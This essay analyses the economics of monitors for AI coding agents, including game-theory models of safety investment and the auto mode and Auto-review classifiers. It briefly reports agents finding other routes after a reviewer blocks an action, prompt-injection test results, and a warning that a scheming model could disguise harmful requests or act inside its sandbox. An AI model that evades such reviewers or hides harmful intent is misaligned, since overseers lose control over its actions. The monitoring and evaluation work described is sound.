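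Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore applied Akerlof's argument to computer security in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006). They pointed out that buyers have no reason to trust a vendor's claim that its software is secure, and that often the vendor does not know either. Buyers therefore refuse to pay extra for security, and vendors have little reason to invest in it. A monitor's maker is in a similar position, because it can count the failures it planted in a test but not the real ones it missed while customers were using it.

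The market for agent monitors is crowded. Inc. Russia reported in September 2026 that Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, had funded 106 companies connected with monitoring agents. A monitor's quality depends partly on the buyer, so the same product could perform well at a bank with clear rules and badly at a firm with none. Chetan Arora, an academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express in *When AI agents slip the leash* that a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against. He expects many firms to deploy agents without writing down what those agents may do.

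A free version lets a team learn within a week how much Watcher costs to run, how long it makes them wait and how often it interrupts them, but not what it missed. Makers therefore have a strong incentive to compete on speed and few interruptions, and a weaker one to compete on catching rare disasters. Speed does matter, and Apollo cites a 2025 survey by the security company Snyk in which 80 percent of developers said they bypassed their organisation's rules on AI code security. But a monitor could become faster and interrupt less by checking less, and its customers would probably be pleased.

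Reputation is another substitute for direct knowledge, and Apollo has more of it than most start-ups. Its several years of published research and assessments for leading AI companies would be hard for a careless vendor to imitate. An agreement with OpenAI may raise its standing further. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with four outside assessors, including Apollo. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether its models could covertly work against their developers and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

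The agreement also makes Apollo's position more awkward, because Apollo will be judging a company whose models it buys and whose hooks it needs. It therefore has something to lose if its reports cause offence. A group of evaluators had already argued in an open letter, described in the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. It is debatable whether buying models and using hooks counts as such business, and the mission director's seat gives Apollo some protection against commercial pressure. Still, a buyer who trusts Watcher because of Apollo's independence should want to know how much of Apollo's income depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

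An independent test of competing monitors on the same recorded sessions would give buyers better information than any vendor's reputation. Someone would have to collect realistic failures, keep them secret from the tool makers and replace them as agents changed. Once the results were public, buyers could use them without paying towards the test. If the tool makers paid for it, their conflict of interest would still give buyers reason to doubt the results.

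## Three models of how model developers and their customers split the cost of safety

Tool makers such as Apollo sell protection beyond the safety that model developers build in, so they have less to sell when developers do more. Three papers use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to model how developers and their customers divide the work of making AI safe.

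*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models a developer and its customers, who each improve an AI product and share the revenue. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds safety and a regulator to that game. Tsoy models one developer that sells access to several competing firms.

| | Fine-tuning game (2023) | Regulation game (2025) | Tsoy's game |
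|---|---|---|---|
| Players | A developer and one or more specialists | The same, plus a regulator | A developer and two or more competing deployers |
| What the firms improve | Performance | Safety, or safety and performance | Safety |
| What they bargain over | Shares of the revenue | Shares of the revenue | Access fees |
| Order of moves | Firms bargain, developer invests, specialists invest | Regulator announces rules, firms bargain, developer invests, specialists invest | Developer invests, firms bargain, deployers invest, deployers compete for sales |

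A specialist is a deployer that adapts a general model to one field, such as medical screening, and sells the result.

### Contributors, free-riders and abstainers

In the fine-tuning game, revenue depends on how well the finished product performs. In an example from Laufer and colleagues, the developer receives 80 percent of the revenue. The developer raises performance to 21, and the specialist then raises it to 25. The product earns 25, so the developer receives 20 and the specialist 5.

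Even a developer that could dictate the split would often leave the specialist a share. Suppose each firm's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes, and the specialist can make the same improvement at half the developer's cost. Under the paper's formulas, the developer then makes the most profit by taking two-thirds of the revenue. That profit is a third higher than if it took everything, because a specialist with no share does no work. Laufer and colleagues compare this to Apple, which lets outside programmers build iPhone apps and shares the revenue with them.

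Specialists respond to a deal in one of three ways. Contributors improve the model before they sell it, free-riders sell it unchanged, and abstainers do not use it. Laufer and colleagues show that the choice can usually be predicted from the specialist's position before the specialist does any work.

| Would the specialist's share cover its costs with the model as it comes? | Would a little extra work pay for itself? | Type |
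|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Contributor |
| Yes | No | Free-rider |
| No | Yes | Contributor or abstainer |
| No | No | Abstainer |

In the third row, the specialist contributes if some larger amount of work would make the product profitable, and otherwise stays out.

The paper is about performance, but the same test works for safety that customers will pay for. Suppose a firm sells a chatbot for tenants with legal questions and splits the revenue equally with the model's developer. With the model as supplied, the chatbot would bring in $100,000 a year and cost the firm $20,000 to set up, so the firm goes ahead. A round of safety testing would cost the firm $10,000 and add $15,000 to revenue, but the firm would keep only $7,500 of that. It therefore skips the testing and is a free-rider, although the testing would have left the two firms $5,000 better off in total.

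Unlike someone who enjoys a public good without paying, this kind of free-rider pays for the model through the developer's share of the revenue. The developer may be quite happy with such a customer, but a tool maker would be less happy, since a firm that sees no profit in extra safety work will not buy a monitor either.

### Why two firms add less safety than one would

In a simple version of the regulation game, safety is the only quality that matters, and buyers pay more for a safer product. If either firm refuses to take part, both earn nothing. The example numbers below are based on the paper's formulas and are in arbitrary units.

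The developer raises safety from zero to b0, at a cost of b0². The specialist raises it from b0 to b1, at a cost of (b1 − b0)². The product earns 4 × b1, and the firms split this in half, so

developer's profit = 2 × b1 − b0²

specialist's profit = 2 × b1 − (b1 − b0)²

Solving such a game starts with the last move, which is the specialist's. Each extra unit of safety brings the specialist 2, and adding slightly more costs it 2 × (b1 − b0) per unit. That cost reaches 2 when the specialist has added 1, so the specialist stops there whatever the developer has done. The developer knows this, makes the same calculation for its own part and also adds 1. Safety ends up at 2, and each firm earns 4 − 1 = 3.

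If one company owned both firms, it would count the full 4 that each unit of safety earns. Each division would add 2 units, so safety would reach 4 and combined profit would rise from 6 to 8. The separate firms add less because each pays the full cost of its work but keeps only half of what that work earns. With equal costs, changing the split would leave safety at 2, because a larger share for the developer makes it add more and the specialist add less by the same amount.

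The paper does not consider people outside the deal. To extend it, suppose that each unit of safety is also worth 4 to them. Each unit is then worth 8 in total, and the best outcome for everyone is for each firm to add 4, which brings safety to 8.

| Who makes the decisions | Safety | Firms' combined profit | Outsiders' benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate firms | 2 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
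| One company that owns both | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Someone who counts everyone's benefit | 8 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

Revenue sharing accounts for the gap between 2 and 4, and the spillover accounts for the gap between 4 and 8. The same two gaps appear in the worked example of the $100,000 monitor.

A subsidy that ignored the sharing gap would leave safety below the best level. Suppose a government paid the firms 4 per unit on the outsiders' behalf, and they split it in half like the rest of their income. Each would then receive 4 per unit in total and add 2 units of safety, so safety would reach 4, half of what is best for everyone. To raise safety to 8, the government would have to pay 12 per unit, three times what each unit is worth to outsiders.

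### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 1.9 but sets no requirement for the developer. The product already exceeds this level, at 2. Assume the firms keep their half-and-half split.

Without the rule, if the developer did no safety work, the product's safety level would be only 1, because the specialist would still add only 1. With the rule, the specialist has to bring the product up to 1.9 however little the developer has done, so the developer adds nothing. The specialist does all the work at a cost of 1.9² = 3.61 and receives 3.8, half of the revenue of 7.6. This leaves it with 0.19, which is more than the zero it would get by not taking part.

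| | No rule | Floor of 1.9 on the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adds | 1 | 0 |
| Specialist adds | 1 | 1.9 |
| Safety | 2 | 1.9 |
| Developer's profit | 3 | 3.8 |
| Specialist's profit | 3 | 0.19 |

Safety falls slightly, but the firms' combined profit falls from 6 to 3.99. Costs rise with the square of effort, so the one firm now doing the work spends more than two firms would if they shared it.

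A floor below 1.5 would have no effect in this example, since the developer would earn less than its usual 3 by leaving the work to the specialist. Floors between 1.5 and 2 reduce safety, and the largest drop, about a quarter, comes just above 1.5. Floors above 2 raise safety, but the developer may still shift work onto the specialist. With a floor of 3, for instance, the developer adds about 0.55, just enough to keep the specialist from leaving, and the specialist earns nothing.

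Laufer and colleagues proved that every game of this form in which both firms get some of the revenue has a weak floor on the specialist that backfires. The range of harmful floors widens as the developer's share grows. In the example, harmful floors start at 1.75 if the developer takes a quarter of the revenue and at about 1.26 if it takes three-quarters.

The rule does less harm if the firms can renegotiate after they hear about it. In the paper's example, revenue is 1 per unit, safety is 0.5 without a rule, and the rule sets a floor of 0.49. When the firms renegotiate, they choose the split that gives them the highest combined profit. The developer takes about 88 percent of the revenue and does half of the work. Safety still falls to 0.49, but combined profit hardly changes because the firms continue to share the work. The specialist makes no profit whether or not the firms renegotiate.

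Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the firms could improve performance as well as safety. A safety floor could backfire there too, again when it was just below the level the firms would have reached without it. In other examples, where the rule applied only to the specialist, the developer spent only on performance and left all the safety work to the specialist. In an example with three specialists, a floor on them made the product less safe in two of the three fields.

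### Rules that bind both firms

The two firms could earn more if each promised to add 2, but the specialist would not keep its promise. Once the developer had added 2, the specialist could raise its profit from 4 to 5 by adding 1 instead of 2, which would cut the developer's profit from 4 to 2. The developer expects this and adds only 1.

A regulator can solve this problem by requiring a safety level of at least 2 from the developer and at least 4 for the finished product. Both firms then do what they would have liked to promise, safety doubles from 2 to 4, and each firm's profit rises from 3 to 4. Laufer and colleagues call this use of regulation a commitment device and suggest it may explain why some companies openly ask for rules.

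The argument is weaker where the firms could achieve the same result with a contract. A developer and a large bank could write safety requirements into their agreement and sue if the other side failed to meet them. In the model, a regulator measures safety exactly and punishes every breach. If safety in practice is too hard to measure to enforce a contract, a regulator will struggle to measure it too.

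Floors that suit the firms are also well below what is best for outsiders. In the extended example, floors of 4 for the developer and 8 for the product would reach the best total, but both firms would earn nothing, and with slightly higher floors they would drop the product. Companies can therefore sincerely ask for regulation and still prefer a level that leaves most of the spillover gap open.

### Paying for safety before agreeing the price

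In both games by Laufer and colleagues, the firms agree on how to divide the money before anyone invests. In Tsoy's model, the developer pays for safety training first and then negotiates an access fee with each deployer. Each deployer can then add its own safety training before competing with the others for sales.

Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage an agency's reputation. In the main version of Tsoy's model, the developer suffers no such damage. It gains from safety only because the agencies will pay higher fees for a safer AI model.

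Each agency compares using the model with going without it. The agency and the developer divide the difference, and Tsoy calls the developer's fraction its bargaining power. Each pair negotiates separately and takes the other deals as given.

The developer's safety data help all the agencies, but each example is less useful to an agency than one from its own records. Tsoy represents this difference with a number called transferability. If transferability is ½, 100 examples from the developer help an agency as much as √100 = 10 of its own.

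Suppose there are 20 agencies and each example costs $1 to collect. Each agency wants the protection it would get from 30 examples of its own, and makes up whatever the developer's work does not cover. Transferability and the developer's bargaining power are both ½, and agencies pay a flat fee. The table ignores any safety the model had before this training.

| Examples from the developer | Examples from each agency | Total spending on safety | Extra fees to the developer | Developer's profit on the work |
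|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | $600 | $0 | $0 |
| 25 | 25 | $525 | $50 | $25 |
| 100 | 20 | $500 | $100 | $0 |

The industry as a whole would do best if the developer collected 100 examples, which would cost $100 and save the agencies $200. But the developer pays the whole cost and gets only half of the savings in fees, so it stops at 25. The agencies do pay more for a safer model, but the increase is only a share of the benefit, and the developer has already spent the money when they negotiate.

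All three rows give the agencies the same protection. The developer's under-investment wastes $25 because 20 agencies each collect five examples that the developer could have collected for all of them. An outsider who deals with one of the chatbots would not notice the difference.

While the agencies are still adding their own data, the developer invests a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the best amount, where φ is its bargaining power and ρ is transferability. If both are ½, the fraction is ¼. If φ stays at ½ and ρ is ¾, it is 1/16. The shortfall is therefore largest for the most transferable safety work, which is the work most worth doing once for everybody.

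The developer collects the data once and receives a fee from each customer, so its return grows with the number of customers. With 40 agencies, it would collect 100 examples instead of 25, and the best amount would rise from 100 to 400. With 120, it would collect 900, which are worth 30 to each agency, and the agencies would stop collecting their own. The safety of the chatbots would then depend entirely on the developer, and any shortfall in its spending would make them less safe.

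Fees per token (the unit of text in which developers measure usage) make the problem worse because they raise an agency's cost of serving each customer, so each dollar the developer receives reduces the agency's profit by more than a dollar. If an agency's trips are fairly close substitutes for its rivals' (½ on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the hypothetical developer would collect about 15 examples instead of 25.

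Together, the 20 agencies could afford to pay the developer to go from 25 to 100 examples. The change would reduce the developer's profit by $25 and leave each agency $2.50 better off after fees, so a contribution of $1.25 from each agency would cover the developer's loss. But each agency negotiates alone, and would gain most if only the other 19 paid.

Tsoy considers several ways a regulator could intervene. It could require the developer to invest more, which in the example would save the industry $25 without changing safety. A subsidy to the developer would also help, and the regulator could recover part of the cost by taxing the firms. Shifting some of the existing liability for accidents from the agencies to the developer would change only the fees, because the developer would charge the agencies for the liability it took on. Adding new liability would raise investment if training could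 prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it would make the whole business less profitable and might reduce investment.

Tsoy also argues that rival developers would not change the result much. An agency with another possible supplier can negotiate a lower fee, but the extra value of a safer model and the developer's reason to invest stay the same. This argument depends on some cost of switching, because without it rival developers would bid their fees down until none made a profit.

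### Customers who spend too much

Competition between the agencies has the opposite effect from hold-up. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can offer more trips and take bookings from its rivals. Part of its gain is a loss for the others, so agencies spend more on safety than would be best for their combined profit.

The size of the effect depends on the number of competitors. If, as before, the agencies' trips are fairly close substitutes and doubling the safety data halves the cost of preventable accidents, Tsoy's formulas imply that two agencies would each aim for about 15 percent more safety data than would maximise industry profit. With 20 agencies, each would aim for about 2.7 times the amount that would maximise industry profit.

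Much of this excess disappears when the measure includes travellers as well as agencies. Competition over safety lowers costs, so trips are cheaper and people take more of them. By this measure, the 20 agencies overspend by only about 8 percent and the two agencies underspend by about 13 percent. The measure still leaves out harm from the chatbots' mistakes to travellers or anyone else. The claim that customers over-invest in safety is therefore mostly about the firms' profits.

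### Why Tsoy finds no backfiring

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level for deployers never reduces safety or the developer's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' earlier paper to that paper's simplified quadratic costs and to its not modelling competition and bargaining directly. But the firms in the earlier paper do bargain, and the formulas point to two more specific causes.

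The models differ in how customers respond to a careless developer. The specialist in the regulation game adds 1 whatever the developer has done, so without a rule a careless developer ends up with a poor product. A floor of 1.9 protects the developer from that result. Tsoy's agencies aim for a total of 30 and fill whatever gap the developer leaves, so a floor of 29 gives the developer no extra protection.

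The other cause is the timing of the payment. In the regulation game, the developer's half of the revenue stays the same when the specialist takes over its work. In Tsoy's model, an agency that has to collect more of its own data gains less from using the developer's AI model and will pay a lower fee, so the developer bears part of any cost it pushes onto its customers.

Which model fits better probably depends on the customer. A hospital that will not release a chatbot until it passes a fixed set of tests is like one of Tsoy's agencies. A start-up that can spare one engineer for a month before launch is more like the specialist, and a weak rule aimed at start-ups could let the developer do less. Nobody has tested either model against data on what developers and deployers actually spend. A regulator unsure which model is right could put some requirements on the developer as well, since that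 removes the danger in the game by Laufer and colleagues and does not reduce safety in Tsoy's.

### What the models leave out

In all three papers, firms care about safety or performance because it affects their revenue or costs. Harm to outsiders matters to them only if it leads to lost sales, a penalty or a rule. Tsoy's main results leave out even the direct harm to consumers, which an appendix adds. Counting that harm usually justifies more safety spending, but it can justify less if training cannot prevent most of the accidents. Safer models are cheaper to use, so firms use them more and the unpreventable accidents become more common.

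Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risk and deals only with smaller errors that become predictably rarer as training data grow. An AI system that deceived its developer might not become predictably less dangerous with more data. It could also cause harm far larger than the value of any of the firms, so no fine or loss of customers could make them bear all of it.

The firms in these games also know how safe the product is, but Watcher's customers do not, as discussed earlier with the lemons problem. A deployer that cannot tell how much safety the developer has supplied does not know how much to add.

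None of the papers includes an independent tool maker, but one can be added to the simple game with safety at 2 and no rule. Suppose the tool maker can add t units of safety at a cost of t², the same cost as for the other two firms, and sells them to the specialist. Each unit is worth 2 to the specialist, so the tool maker charges 2 per unit and adds one unit, which raises safety to 3.

| | Gain from the extra unit |
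|---|---|
| Tool maker | 1 (income of 2, less a cost of 1) |
| Specialist | 0 |
| Developer | 2 |
| Outsiders | 4 |

The developer gains twice as much as the tool maker and pays nothing. The tool maker captures 25 percent of the value, since it earns 2 from a unit worth 8 to everyone combined. If the specialist could set the price instead, it would offer 1, and the tool maker would add only half a unit.

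The developer would also lose by subsidising every unit, because it would be paying for the one the specialist was going to buy anyway. Paying only for a second unit could work. That unit would cost the tool maker 3 to add and earn it 2 from the specialist, so the developer and the tool maker would both gain from any payment between 1 and 2. But the developer would have to be sure that the second unit would not have been added without the payment.

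Giving the tool maker a share of the product's revenue would not help either. If the three firms split the revenue equally, each would add two-thirds of a unit of safety, for a total of 2, the same as without the tool maker. The total cost would fall because three firms shared the work, but the developer and the specialist would each earn about 2.2 instead of 3, so they would have no reason to agree to the split.

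A market for tools would not stop weak rules from backfiring. Suppose competition keeps the price of tools at cost, so that the specialist can split its work with a tool maker. Without a rule, safety is then 3. If the regulator sets a safety floor of 2.9 for the specialist, the developer again contributes nothing, safety falls to 2.9, and the developer's profit rises from 5 to 5.8. With the tools, the specialist keeps a profit of about 1.6, compared with almost nothing without them.

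In Tsoy's model, a tool maker would be in much the same position as the developer. It could collect attack data once and sell protection to all 20 agencies, so its return would grow with its number of customers. It would also tend to invest too little, because it would have to pay for the work before agreeing prices. Unlike the developer, it would face hold-up from both its customers and the developer, which could restrict the access its tool needs.

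The developer's safety work would not hurt the tool maker's sales at first. Each agency wants protection worth 30 examples, and the developer's 25 examples give each agency protection worth only 5, so the tool maker can supply up to 25. If the developer had more customers and collected 400 examples, it would provide 20 of the 30, and no agency would pay the tool maker for more than the remaining 10.

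## Claude Code's auto mode: a model developer supplies its own safety layer

In Tsoy's travel example, a tool maker can sell only the protection that the model developer has not already supplied. Anthropic began to supply much more of it in 2026, when it built auto mode into Claude Code. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, checks what the agent is about to do and approves or blocks it. Apollo and others already offered monitors that did this. Auto mode is an example of platform entry, in which a platform's owner offers its own version of a product that third parties already supply there.

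### From research preview to default

Before auto mode, users of Claude Code either approved each risky action or switched the checks off. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* describes auto mode, which Anthropic released in March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. Its classifier blocked actions such as mass deletions in cloud storage and allowed ordinary work in the project folder. After a block, the agent looked for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code went back to asking the user.

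On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August unless the user or an administrator had chosen a different setting. For these plans, Anthropic also stopped charging for the extra tokens that the classifier uses.

Enterprise customers, and those who pay by the token through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider, kept the old default for about six weeks longer. According to Anthropic's release notes, these customers moved on 19 September to a version of the classifier that runs on the server at no extra charge, and by 28 September interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan and provider. Some exceptions remain, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. Administrators can switch auto mode off, and it is not the default for organisations that use Anthropic's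 settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Some customers may also still pay for the classifier if the software that relays their requests drops the server's review.

Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, complained that the new default loosened oversight on teams that updated, without anyone approving the change. Claude Code does show a notice the first time it starts in auto mode, but a developer can click through it without the company's approval. Hightower (2026), in *Claude Code*, thinks the classifier is better than a tired reviewer, but warns that a firm whose written rules require a developer to approve each action loses that control when the default changes.

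OpenAI released a counterpart, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and asks permission when it needs to act outside it. With Auto-review, a second agent answers these requests in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on use inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found another way to proceed in 4 of the 7 refused cases, so the user had to answer 3 questions instead of 720.

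OpenAI has been more cautious about the default. *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026) explains that in May 2026 Codex still sent these requests to the user unless someone changed a setting. The August release made switching easier but not automatic. OpenAI has been more open about the design. The reviewer's code and rules are public, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains how firms can replace parts of the rules with their own.

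### The evidence for the default

Anthropic's case for auto mode starts with how badly the old permission checks worked. Users approved 97 percent of permission requests, although they rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans. By June 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point switched the checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

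To compare auto mode with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic then checked what auto mode would have done with the same commands. Its published totals imply the following breakdown.

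| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not change.

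The gap is so large that the study's weaknesses probably do not reverse it. The testers may have been more careless than a developer with a company database at stake, though knowing that someone was watching may have made them more careful. A more important limit is that the study compared auto mode with a person who clicks through requests, not with an independent monitor. Few security specialists would dispute that auto mode beats such a person. The block rate also does not measure how often auto mode would stop harmless commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100 percent.

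Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data, and had an AI model grade the harm. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Users still had to choose auto mode at the time, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they gave the agent.

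Two outside companies ran further tests. Anthropic commissioned one of them, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text that an agent reads to turn the agent against its user. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

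Auto mode accounts for little of this result. In the same test, with every check switched off, an average of only 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. Auto-review cut the rate for OpenAI's model from 19.03 percent to 5.83 percent. The results are good evidence that Claude models resist these attacks, but they are stronger evidence for the value of Auto-review than for the value of auto mode.

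Apollo carried out the other outside test, a two-week pilot in which it planted failures in recorded coding sessions and told Anthropic what the classifier had missed. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12 percent to 7 percent. That figure is based partly on examples Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, so the improvement did not come only from tuning the classifier to the ones Anthropic had seen. Anthropic paid for the testers and for Trajectory Labs but does not say who paid for Apollo's pilot. It published all of the results itself.

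Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He points out that it still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation before he believes that Anthropic has solved prompt injection.

### Why Anthropic gives the classifier away

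A monitor makes an agent more useful, so Anthropic, which sells the agent, has a reason to supply one. A user who has to approve an action every few minutes cannot leave Claude Code running overnight. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes). Those users chose auto mode and may already have been more enthusiastic, but even a much smaller increase could pay for the classifier.

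As a hypothetical example, suppose a customer buys $100 of tokens a month, which cost the developer $60 to supply, leaving it $40. Running the classifier on that usage costs the developer another $2. If the classifier leads the customer to use 25 percent more, the developer earns $50 and spends $2.50 on the classifier, so it is $7.50 better off. It breaks even if usage rises by about 5 percent.

The calculation applies to customers who pay by the token. People on Pro and Max plans pay a fixed monthly fee for use up to a limit, so a longer run costs Anthropic money and brings in no extra revenue at first. Anthropic earns a return later if heavy users move to a more expensive plan or remain customers. It still started with these plans, perhaps because individual subscribers don't need an administrator's approval.

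The developer can also supply a monitor more cheaply than a tool maker. Watcher's customers pay the model companies' list prices for the AI models that grade each action, while Anthropic pays only its own cost of running them. Anthropic also doesn't have to persuade anyone to install a separate tool.

A developer that owns its monitor also avoids the bargaining problems in the earlier examples. It collects the gain from extra usage directly, and no other company can change the terms of access after it has invested. A developer's entry can therefore close the gap between the firms, but it leaves most of the spillover gap open.

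### What happens to independent makers

The maker of GuardClaw, a free monitor for coding agents, responded the day Anthropic announced auto mode. In *We Built Claude’s Auto Mode for Every Agent, Running on Your Mac*, he describes himself as a solo researcher and treats the launch as validation, because Anthropic had shipped to millions of users the idea he had been working on for months.

He also argued that people should still use GuardClaw. It runs a small model on the user's own computer, so no code leaves the machine, and it works with Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and several other agents. It also costs nothing to run. He estimated that checking the 467,868 actions it had analysed on his machine would have cost about $483 with Anthropic's cheapest model. The first two advantages remain, but the price advantage disappeared in August for subscribers on the plans where Anthropic stopped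 charging. Because GuardClaw was free, he had no sales to lose, and a company with salaries to pay might have reacted less favourably.

Studies of platform entry in app stores and online shops have found mixed effects. In *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2018) studied Google Photos, which Google released for Android phones in 2015. They followed 6,620 apps and compared photography apps with similar apps in markets that Google had not entered. Google's entry made major updates to photography apps 9.6 percent more likely. The researchers concluded that Google Photos had increased interest in photography apps generally, and that developers were responding more to this attention than to competition from Google. The effect was strongest for larger developers with a wider range of products.

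Wen and Zhu (2019) found the opposite among Android developers who expected Google to enter their market. Their *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses* compares threatened apps with others before and after the threat grew. Developers updated the threatened apps about 5 percent less and raised their prices by about 2 percent. They shifted some of their effort to new apps and to apps that Google was not threatening. Wen and Zhu suggest that this shift may have reduced waste, because many of the apps offered similar features.

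Amazon competes with the outside sellers who use its site. *Competing with complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018) tracked about 164,000 products that only outside sellers offered. Ten months later, Amazon was selling about 3 percent of them itself. It tended to pick successful products and avoid those that took sellers more effort to build up. The sellers it competed with became less inclined to expand on the site, although demand for the products rose and buyers paid less for shipping.

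The difference probably depends on whether the owner's product replaces the third party's or leads people to it. Someone who buys a kettle from Amazon does not need another seller's kettle, but someone who starts organising pictures in Google Photos may want a separate app to edit them. Timing could matter too, since Wen and Zhu measured how developers responded when they feared entry, before the owner's product could bring them any new attention.

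A monitor that only stops a coding agent from deleting the wrong folder is in the same position as the kettle seller, because auto mode does the same job and is already switched on. A tool that applies one company's rules to several agents, or that keeps its checks on the customer's own machines, is more like the photo editor. Amazon's avoidance of products that take a lot of effort also suggests that a tool maker might be safer doing slow work that a model developer has little reason to take on, such as fitting a monitor to a particular bank's internal rules. The bank may have learned that it needed such rules only when auto mode became the default.

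Entering the market also made Anthropic a customer, because it needed outsiders to find faults in its classifier and commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it. Testing could replace some of the income that tool makers lose on monitors, but a model developer then pays for the assessment of its own product. Larger firms have also bought guardrail start-ups such as Promptfoo. These acquisitions give founders another way to make money and platform owners another way to enter the market.

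Nobody has yet measured how auto mode affected the market for monitors. Y Combinator had reportedly funded 106 agent-monitoring companies by September 2026, but that count does not separate investments made before the August default from those made after it, so it is not evidence either way.

### A free default compared with a better monitor

A monitor prevents a share of total harm roughly equal to its catch rate multiplied by the share of use it covers. Suppose 100 equally risky firms use the same agent, and ten of them buy Watcher's Lite configuration, which catches 88.4 percent of serious failures in Apollo's tests. If the other 90 have no checks, Lite prevents 8.8 percent of the total harm. A free default covering all 100 firms would prevent more than that with a catch rate of 9 percent. If the other 90 firms check by hand and catch 13.6 percent, as the testers did, the default has to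 catch about 21 percent to prevent more harm. Auto mode's catch rate is far above either threshold if its 89 percent holds in real work.

This matters most for outsiders, who bear half of the harm in the example. They can't influence whether a careless firm buys a monitor, and the firms least interested in safety are probably the least likely to pay for it. Vonk (2026) observes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to people who never thought about it. A subsidy for an optional tool would first have to reach those people.

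A free default can also prevent so much harm that a paid monitor is no longer worth buying. The firm in the Watcher example faced $70,000 of expected harm a year and bore half of it, and Lite at $20,000 was its best choice. If auto mode prevents 89 percent of the harm, $7,700 remains. Lite would then save the firm about $3,400 and society as a whole about $6,800, both far less than it costs. Apollo would lose the sale, but society would be better off without the sale.

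By the same arithmetic, there is still a market among riskier firms, but the spillover problem returns. Adding Lite to auto mode is worth its cost to society when a firm's total expected harm without any checks exceeds about $206,000 a year. A firm that bears half the harm would not buy Lite until that total reached about $411,000.

Those thresholds assume that Lite would catch 88.4 percent of what auto mode misses, which is generous because two checks often miss the same things. The testers refused 14.6 percent of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2 percent of those it allowed. A second monitor is worth more if it misses different things from the first, and one built on another company's models is more likely to do so than one built by the agent's own developer.

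Auto mode has wide coverage, but its weakness is that Anthropic decides both how strict the classifier should be and how to report its performance. Anthropic has a reason to be lenient because each block interrupts work it would like to continue. It also has a reason to be strict, since a public disaster would hurt it far more than a few blocked commands. Independent makers face similar pressure to be lenient from customers who dislike interruptions, but they can publish comparisons that embarrass the developer. Anthropic's tests compared auto mode with human reviewers, OpenAI's equivalent and no checks, but included no third-party monitor. Running one on the 1,053 recorded commands would have taken fairly little extra work.

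The classifier also follows the user's instructions. Users can unblock some requests by naming and approving the specific action, although Anthropic has designed the classifier never to approve certain things, such as sending secrets to an outside server. Like Watcher, it therefore does little to protect outsiders from a user who wants to harm them. These systems also leave some extreme risks unaddressed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a scheming model, which could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

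Auto mode covers only Anthropic's own products. A firm that uses both Claude Code and Codex has two reviewers with different rules, and a user of a smaller company's agent may have none. Independent monitors can cover all of these agents, but only if enough customers pay for them. If the free default reviewers took most customers on the two largest agents, users of other agents could lose a tool that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has any reason to replace. Free open classifiers might fill part of that gap.

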